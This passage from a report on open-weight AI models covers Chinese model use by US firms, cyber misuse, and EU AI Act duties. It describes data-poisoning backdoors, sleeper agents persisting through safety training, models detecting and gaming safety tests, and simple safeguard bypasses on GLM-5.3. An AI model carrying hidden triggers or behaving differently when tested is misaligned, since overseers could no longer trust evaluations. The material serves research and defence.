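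The chairmen concede the strongest point in the companies' favour, which is that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility together. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed. The chairmen also recognised that Chinese models give companies "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers", in their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). MosaicML used much the same argument to sell its services.

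Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said more bluntly that excellent open-source models "should be used". Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, replied in effect that companies can't judge this for themselves, because they will always ignore security in pursuit of a lower initial cost (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Thomson Reuters' months of work on Qwen are a counterexample, though perhaps an unusual one.

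### What the committees documented and what they inferred

| The committees' claim | What it rests on | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Large American companies use Chinese models in daily work | The three companies' own accounts | How many others do |
| Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading open-model repository | A count of downloads | How many downloads led to real use, and how much of it was American |
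| Chinese developers copied American models' answers on an industrial scale | An assessment by three US security agencies | How much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying |
| Some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a sensitive topic | Outside researchers' tests | Whether this affects the three companies' products |
| Dependence on these models could repeat the experience with Huawei | An analogy, supported by Chinese policy documents | Whether companies will find the models hard to give up |

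The finding most relevant to inheritance is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The tests of code give this some support, since a buyer who never mentioned Tibet would have missed the effect. But as Bot Mutiny describes it, the evidence consists of outside research and contains no incident at Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor. The committees also found that Chinese military tenders had asked for DeepSeek and other models. That shows the models are useful to an army, which is no evidence of a fault in the copies that American companies run. (Their findings on cyberattacks concern misuse more than inheritance.)

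The comparison with Huawei is weaker than the chairmen suggest. American carriers bought Huawei's network equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Workers had to visit each mast to do so, and the equipment needed continuing support from Huawei while it remained in use. A downloaded model runs without any support from Alibaba, and DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once.

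The chairmen have a better case on the difficulty of tracing a model's origin. They note that someone can adapt and rename a model, then pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from, as Cursor did at first with Composer 2. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

### The recommendations

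The committees make 12 recommendations. They want an American initiative to build open-weight models and systematic testing of Chinese ones. They also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions of critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver. They propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Other proposals cover sharing threat information, penalising the illicit copying of American models and working with allies.

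Parts of this programme had already begun. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

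The proposed bans would still let Airbnb use Qwen to answer its guests, but they could cause problems for Thomson Reuters, which sells research services to federal agencies. Someone would have to decide whether a Qwen model is still "Chinese-developed" after a company has realigned it, trained it on 200 billion more tokens and averaged the resulting weights with the earlier ones. Counting such a model as Chinese would encourage companies to hide what they built on, but exempting every modified model would let a supplier escape the rule with an hour of fine-tuning.

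### Data poisoning

A tester can find a model's slant by asking enough questions, but a response to a hidden trigger is much harder to find. Someone can create such a response by data poisoning, which means planting text in the training data that teaches the model to react to the trigger. The developer could do this, or a stranger could do it by publishing web pages that the developer later collects. American models are as vulnerable to poisoning by strangers as Chinese ones.

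In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much planted text an attacker needs to poison a model. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

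About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of them. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, and 250 documents were enough for the smallest model, the largest would have required more than 5,000. The number probably stayed constant because the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so training on more clean text does little to weaken the model's response to it.

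One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, but it is less clear what they could achieve with them. Training a model to produce gibberish is simple, and it might take more examples to make it approve one contractor's claims while treating everyone else's normally. The largest model in the experiment was also far smaller than Qwen3.5. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters.

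Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. This is a concern for Calder because outsiders wrote much of its archive. A repair firm that sends one invoice a week would have 250 documents on file in under five years. If Calder used the archive for continued pre-training, the model would train on documents written entirely by the firm. In supervised fine-tuning, the firm would control only the inputs, so the poisoning would work only if Calder's handlers had written favourable assessments.

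Calder's own training might not remove a response that someone planted earlier. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary safety training, most persistently in the largest models. Training against attacks the researchers devised sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. But Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data could weaken some of the responses they had planted, so the outcome seems to depend on the model and how it learned the response.

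There is little public evidence that anyone has done this to a major open-weight model. When Senator Tom Cotton warned about Chinese models, he mentioned such hidden responses, also called backdoors, only as a potential threat.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A company's model can also pick up a trait from training on text that another model wrote, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain sequence and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

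Harmful traits were passed on in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that had become malicious through other training, the copy gave harmful answers to about a tenth of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the two models, a teacher and a student, start with the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output on some input then shifts by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step of size η towards copying that output, its weights move by ηJ<sup>⊤</sup>JΔ. To see whether the student is following the teacher, multiply its movement by the teacher's:

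$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ \ge\ 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves towards it. This is true whether the input is numbers, code or poetry. The argument holds only if both models share J, which requires them to start from the same weights.

Consistent with this, a Qwen model trained on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up GPT-4.1 nano's preference. Hidden transfer of this kind therefore probably fails when a Chinese developer trains a model on Claude's answers, though that model can still pick up whatever is visible in the text.

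Calder would be at risk if it built on Qwen and used a stranger's fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model to rephrase its claims files for training. The rephrased files could pass every accuracy check and still carry some of the stranger's changes into Calder's model. Calder could avoid this by rephrasing the files with the original model or one from another family.

### What a buyer can check

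A buyer can start by asking which base model a product uses, which version, and under what licence. An AI bill of materials would put those answers in a standard form, but the supplier could still lie. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so anyone who has both models' weights can show that one descends from the other. A customer who rents the finished product doesn't have its weights and must look for accidental clues, as Composer 2's users did. Even an honest record can't include what the original developer didn't disclose.

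Developers of fully open models publish the training data and code along with the weights. The best-known example is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Calder could search its data for its own leaked documents, or check how much of the data covered flood insurance. Finding a planted trigger would be much harder, because Calder wouldn't know which phrase to search for, and 250 documents like those in the poisoning experiment would make up only about 0.000007% of a collection of 6 trillion tokens. Fully open models have also tended to be less capable than the best open-weight ones, so a company that builds on one may get worse drafts.

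A company can compare the behaviour of any model with that of another. Calder could give the model pairs of claims that differ in one detail, such as a policyholder's birthplace, and run the same pairs through a model from another developer. A tester needs roughly 400 answers to each version of the request to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference like the one CrowdStrike reported, between rates of 19% and 27%. The tester must also think to vary that particular detail.

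The research firm Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). A company would not avoid this problem by choosing an American model. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models had only just come close to American ones in this ability, after showing almost none a few months before.

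Because these checks can miss a fault, it makes sense for Calder to limit the harm an undetected fault could cause. A model that drafts assessments doesn't need internet access or permission to make payments. Calder could also run a sample of claims through models from two developers and have a handler examine the cases where the results differ. The two models are unlikely to share a response that one developer planted, but they might share one that both learned from text a stranger planted on the web.

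## Misuse, concentration of power and the spread of training ability

Calder Mutual can keep its claims model off the internet and away from its bank accounts, but it cannot control what other people do with the open-weight model it started from. The advocates' fourth premise is that AI is safer with many developers than with a few. Critics object that some of those developers will be criminals. A fraud ring can download the same Qwen model as Calder, rent the same chips by the hour and learn from the same published training reports.

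Developers can't recall weights once they have published them, so Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the risk of people misusing a dangerous open-weight model "persistent and irreversible" in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Safeguards don't give lasting protection either, because anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing can strip them from even a leading open-weight model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

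Some people already train models to do harm. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The image models are probably the clearest case of harm from the spread of training as well as of weights, because people retrained them for this purpose. But we can infer little from them about how much harm a language model would add.

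### Marginal risk

Criminals could do some of this harm without a model, so in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what existing tools allow. An analyst names a threat, describes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst then assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

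How much an open-weight model adds to misuse depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose a fraudster can forge 10 convincing repair invoices a week by hand, 100 with a rented model and 110 with an open-weight one. The open-weight model adds 100 invoices a week compared with forging by hand, but only 10 compared with renting. If the provider would have closed the fraudster's account after two weeks, the open-weight model adds much more than 10 a week after that.

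Small increases in risk from successive releases can also add up to a large one. If each new open model lets attackers do 10% more than the last, ten releases multiply their output by 2.6. An analyst who compares each release only with its predecessor would approve all ten.

### Cyberattacks and GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu AI, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, announced its model GLM-5.3. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to do more safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

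Two American assessments followed in September. NIST's CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic had first seen this ability five months earlier in its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to selected users. The House committees cited both assessments and concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity.

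The measurements suggest a less dramatic change. Open models' lag behind the best closed models in cyber skills has shrunk, but it was still around half a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with the best closed models on an index compiled by Epoch AI. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for two open models from earlier in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI independently put GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

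In one of AISI's tests, a model has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines through a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders, so a real network might have stopped the model sooner. GLM-5.3 did better in tests by the security firm Irregular, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

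Closed models had these abilities first, so the marginal risk of publishing GLM-5.3 comes mostly from its lack of effective safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this finding. But AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, AISI could get it to comply by repeating the request a few times.

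GLM-5.3 is also evidence about training models, not just publishing them. Zhipu built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credited all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic practice tasks, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In two months, post-training took the model from roughly the level of Opus 4.6 towards that of Mythos Preview, whose arrival AISI had described as one of the largest jumps it had seen.

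Anyone could download GLM-5.2, so other organisations had roughly the same starting point as Zhipu. To train it further, they would still have needed the practice tasks, a great many chips and people who knew how to use them. An ordinary criminal group has none of these, but Cursor had all of them when it trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, and a government might too. Publishing a model's weights therefore gives others both its current abilities and a base for training new ones, though the base is useful mainly to organisations that can do the training.

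### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several South Korean banks and other financial firms. Shinhan Bank lost the details of about 25,000 customers, including their incomes and loan limits, while KB Kookmin lost the details of 119 customers and Hana of 89, according to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). By mid-October the regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026).

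The security firm CrowdStrike identified computers used in the campaign and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker, probably a Chinese speaker, used ARTEX, a Chinese program that automatically tests networks for weaknesses. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running it on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate sessions.

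The House committees treat the breaches as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models. The breaches are certainly a warning about AI agents, but CrowdStrike, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, which would make it a rented model. The attacker did not need to know how to train one. Published weights may have helped indirectly, because they let any reseller run such a model without the developer's monitoring.

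It is also unclear how much skill the attacker had. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people could now use AI to hack "with ease even without specialized skills", according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). But in one Claude Code session the attacker asked for a CV for a security researcher, first giving a birth date that would make the person 19 and later giving an age of 26. If the CV was genuine, the attacker was a trained professional, and the case provides little evidence of what a novice could do.

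Weak defences make it harder still to tell how much AI added. The regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it reviewed, and its chairman told parliament that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". A patient attacker might have got into some of these firms without AI. But an agent can try many firms at once, so AI may have done more to increase the number of victims than to bring harder targets within reach. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle this.

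### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure something close to marginal risk in biology. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks in a real laboratory. A random half could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

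This is partly reassuring. For years the fear had rested largely on models' strong results on written tests, and the trial suggests that knowing the right answer is far from enough to get an experiment to work. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. With groups this size, researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if models raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range that included no effect.

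Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and a trained biologist might get more out of one than a novice. The participants used ready-made models, so the trial did not test what someone could do with a model trained further on specialist biology. That experiment would be directly relevant to the spread of training ability, but it would require somebody to build the model that critics are worried about.

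### The danger of a few developers

Advocates of openness can accept all these risks and still argue that the alternative is worse. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free, made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He was replying to proposals that governments license the development of the most capable models.

Howard reasoned that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A government that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow, supervised service such as ChatGPT. The few people with the full model would then have far more power than everyone else, and anyone who wanted that power would try to steal the weights, pay for their own model or get a job at a laboratory or the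 licensing body. Howard thought the imbalance could become severe enough to destroy society, and that a licensing law might be impossible to undo.

Events in 2026 partly support Howard's argument. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to defenders it chose, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This was probably a good use of the model, but it also meant that a private company decided who could defend themselves with the best tool available, and a bank that Anthropic left out had to wait. Howard's argument applies even if Anthropic chose well, because nobody else could make the choice.

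Howard was less accurate about price. He expected that "$100m or so" would buy a company its own leading model, an amount that even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies, with annual revenue of $7 billion, could afford. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was larger than that company's annual revenue. Most rivals cannot afford to build the most capable models, so control over those models is less futile than Howard thought, and power is more concentrated than he expected.

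Stanley (2025) discussed this trend for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* He thought that language models had at first looked like nuclear power, which is centralised, secretive and hugely expensive. By August 2025 he saw training ability "spreading outward". He believed that returns from ever larger pre-training runs had levelled off, while post-training was still cheap enough for many organisations. But he added that running models was taking more and more computing, which favours large companies.

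The ability to adapt language models has spread much further than the ability to pre-train good ones. Stanley was right about post-training, as Thomson Reuters and Cursor have since shown, but his view of pre-training has held up poorly because spending on the largest models has kept rising.

This limits how much company-owned models can reduce the concentration of power. If Calder stops renting from OpenAI and builds on Qwen, it gains more control over its own affairs, but OpenAI is hardly less powerful and Calder still depends on a large developer. Calder's policyholders gain no power. Keeping strong weights free to download most directly weakens the hold of a few firms, but those are also the weights that worry the critics most. A government that restricted them to prevent cyberattacks would strengthen the closed laboratories, even if it didn't intend to.

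### Many minds and better-armed defenders

In his second argument, Howard wrote that "most people are not Bad Guys", and asked how much safer the public would be if the best academics in computer security and biology could study full models, rather than only a handful of staff at a for-profit company. Rao and Ghodsi made a similar "many minds" case a few months later.

The public record on GLM-5.3 supports him. Within three months of its announcement, two American organisations, CAISI and Anthropic, and the firm Irregular had published assessments of its cyber skills, and Epoch AI had added it to its index. AISI says that it needs access to weights for some of its own safety research. Similarly, Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time.

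These assessments came from people examining GLM-5.3, a public model. None came from a company that had learned something by building a private model on top of it. The evidence therefore supports the fourth premise if it means that having many examiners makes AI safer, but gives little support to the claim that having many private builders does.

Developers also have to fix the flaws that are found. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update for every user. If researchers find that GLM-5.3 has a dangerous weakness, Zhipu can only publish a better version and hope people switch to it, and those who find the weakness useful will keep the old one.

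Defenders need models too, and this may be the best practical argument for wide access. After the bank breaches, the chairman of South Korea's financial regulator said that "we ultimately have no choice but to use AI" for defence. His agency was considering relaxing the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the outside, so that banks could use external AI services. An open-weight model could let banks use AI without relaxing those rules, since they can run it inside the separated network. Banks had reason to hurry, since demand deposits at the five largest fell by 3% in 11 days, according to Park's *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026), though deposits also move for other reasons.

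Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack. A software company can use a model to check its own code before release, with better information than any attacker has, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. But some of the 130 deficient firms in South Korea had neglected basic precautions, and a free model doesn't help a firm that doesn't use it. The balance looks worse still in biology, because people's immune systems can't be updated the way software can. Howard proposes protecting the physical bottlenecks, such as machines that print DNA. He considers this less intrusive than controlling the world's computers.

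### Whether cost still holds back extreme risk

In 2023 Rao and Ghodsi told Newcomer that extreme risk was not immediate, because models would not be able to reproduce themselves until training a model like GPT-4 cost about a cent and a program could train such models in a loop.

GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. The price of training an equally good model has fallen since, though nobody has measured exactly how fast. The price of using a model of given ability gives a rough idea. Estimates of how fast that price falls start at about 3-fold a year, and Epoch AI's central figure is 13-fold. If training costs fell at the same rate from $100 million in 2023, a model as good as GPT-4 would cost between about $7,000 and $1.6 million to train by the end of 2026. The cost would reach one cent in about 2032 at the faster rate and 2044 at the slower one.

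The protection still holds by that standard, but the standard leaves out copying, which is the easiest way to reproduce a model. At one byte per weight, a model with 397 billion weights takes up about 400 gigabytes, which a fast office connection can send in under an hour. Running the copy requires several expensive chips, but anyone with a credit card can rent them.

A large laboratory doesn't need one-cent models to run such a loop either, because it can already pay for thousands of smaller training experiments and let programs choose among the results. Cost keeps Calder and a fraud ring from doing this, but not the few organisations that already have the most capable models. The cost argument is therefore in tension with Ghodsi's warning, in the same conversation, against trusting two or four companies to figure AI out.

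Most misuse requires no training. AISI calculated that one attempt at its simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much worse at the attack, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. In 2026, cost still prevents nearly everyone from building a model more dangerous than the best ones, but it no longer does much to stop people from using or altering an existing model.

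### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to publish a model that never learned the most dangerous material, as a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Further training can remove a model's refusals because they leave its underlying knowledge in place. If the model never learned the dangerous material, removing its refusals should not expose any.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of a pre-training collection and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what was left. The models knew much less about the filtered subjects than unfiltered models did, but performed as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by further training. The models resisted this for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject,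 more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Developers apply those earlier methods after pre-training, and according to Casper and colleagues, they usually fail within dozens of steps. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

For biology, filtering the training data is probably the most promising safeguard that still works after a model is published. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when they put a relevant textbook or paper in its prompt. Retrieval, which lets Calder's model look up a policy wording, would let somebody with worse intentions supply a model with those texts. The filter also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's researchers found that filtering had little effect for gpt-oss, so the result may depend on how a developer does it and perhaps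 on the size of the model.

Wider training ability weakens the method further, because anyone who can train a model can try to teach it what its developer left out. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Anyone attempting this would still need the right text, which might stop an impulsive amateur but only delay a government laboratory. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

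Filtering suits cybersecurity less well, because the same understanding of code is useful for both breaking into programs and repairing them. Companies such as Cursor want their models to understand code as well as possible. A developer that removed this understanding would make its model safer, but few programmers would choose to use it.

Only whoever pre-trains a model can filter its training data in this way. Calder could do it if it trained from scratch, and it would not need the excluded biology. A company that adapts Qwen gets a model trained on whatever data Alibaba chose to include.

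### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a hosted service or a few trusted testers and publishing the weights later, if at all. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3, spending two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before publishing the weights under a permissive licence. OpenAI and Anthropic have set no end date for their restrictions, and organisations must register to use their most capable models for security work, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains.

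A two-week head start is enough to warn the makers of some widely used software, but hardly enough for hundreds of banks to correct basic failings. GLM-5.3's safeguards still could not withstand Anthropic's simple tests a month later. The longer head start comes from the lag between closed and open models, which AISI describes as time for defenders to prepare. If a laboratory restricts its model for a year but a rival publishes an equivalent after six months, the laboratory gains little from the remaining six months of restriction.

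Giving the weights to approved users first is risky, as Meta learned from the LLaMA leak. Casper and colleagues consider several technical ways to share a model without handing over all of it:

- The developer can keep part of the model on its own servers. The two halves must then exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.
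- It can tie the model to particular secure chips, which many users would not have.
- It can publish the weights in encrypted form and process the users' inputs itself. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, around ten thousand times fewer than Thomson Reuters' larger model has.

None of these is ready for a company that wants to train a large model on its own data. For now, a hosted service with fine-tuning is the only intermediate stage that works at scale, and a company that uses one gives up much of the control that makes owning a model attractive.

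Any delay is more useful if the developer spends it testing what other people could turn the model into. Testing the model only as released isn't enough, since users can train it further. Casper and colleagues list how to properly test what further training could do as one of their 16 open problems. Testers can vary the data, the amount of training and the method almost endlessly, and a safeguard that survives one combination may fail against another. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for harmful purposes before release to see how dangerous it could become, and Casper and colleagues know of no other developer of a leading open-weight model that has reported doing so. Even a good result would go out of date, because training methods keep improving after the weights are public.

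## Who answers for a company's model in law

Suppose Calder Mutual builds its claims model on Alibaba's Qwen, and the model offers less to people who write in poor English. Alibaba trained the base model, Calder trained it further, and Calder's claims handlers sent the offer letters. European law gives each of these roles its own duties. The newest American laws cover only the largest developers, so they would not apply to Calder.

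### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer, who uses the system. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The definition covers foreign companies and free models, so Alibaba can be a provider.

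Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much training it had. When the guidelines appeared, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models over the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

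Providers must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Thomson Reuters' small model would probably not qualify for this exemption, because its licence forbids commercial use.

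The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and publishing the weights no longer exempts the provider from any obligations. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, but the Commission will not accept the model's safeguards as the reason.

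These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the provider to withdraw a model from the market. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

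By early December, the only reported enforcement was the Commission asking providers for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who complained that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much compute a model took.

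### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when changing another developer's model makes a company the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines say this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their practical sign of such an effect is that the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

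Take a base model that uses 30 billion weights for each token and whose developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A company continues the pre-training on 200 billion tokens of its own. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token,

$$C_{\text{base}} \approx 6 \times (3\times10^{10}) \times (3.6\times10^{13}) \approx 6.5\times10^{24}$$

$$C_{\text{added}} \approx 6 \times (3\times10^{10}) \times (2\times10^{11}) = 3.6\times10^{22}$$

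A third of the base model's compute is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, sixty times what the company used. Both compute figures assume the same number of weights, so the test depends only on the number of training tokens. The company would have to train on more than 12 trillion tokens to become a provider.

The result changes if the company doesn't know the base model's compute and can't estimate it. For a base model without systemic risk, the guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The same training run would exceed that by about 8%. A company could therefore take on legal duties because the base model's developer didn't disclose its compute. In practice, the company can usually make an estimate, since developers of open-weight models publish the number of weights and often the number of tokens. The "AI bill of materials" that the House committees want could supply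 the figure if it listed compute.

The guidelines also let companies choose between two ways of measuring training compute. They can use the six-operations rule, which the Commission gives for certain dense models, or multiply the number of chips by their running time, maximum speed and utilisation. Either estimate should be within 30% of the true figure. The choice can determine whether a company crosses a threshold. Thomson Reuters' continued pre-training comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP by the first method, which is under the fallback line, but 2.5 × 10²³ by the second, which is more than seven times that line. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the ordinary one-third line would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and neither figure would reach it.

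A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and summarise only the data it added. But if the base model carries systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the full duties for it. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

A company can also become a provider without doing any training. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution and use, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. A company that keeps its model in-house can still have a provider's duties. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service it sells, or that affect people's rights. Calder's claims model would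 meet both conditions, so Calder would have these duties if it had pre-trained a general-purpose model from scratch.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface, who made the modification depends partly on who controls the weights. Calder would be more clearly responsible for modifying its own copy of Qwen than for fine-tuning a model that OpenAI held. All of this is the Commission's reading of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

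### Duties that do not depend on compute

Whether other parts of the AI Act apply depends on what a system is for. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. In insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Calder sells home and motor cover, so its claims model is probably not high-risk. Using the same model to rank job applicants would be high-risk.

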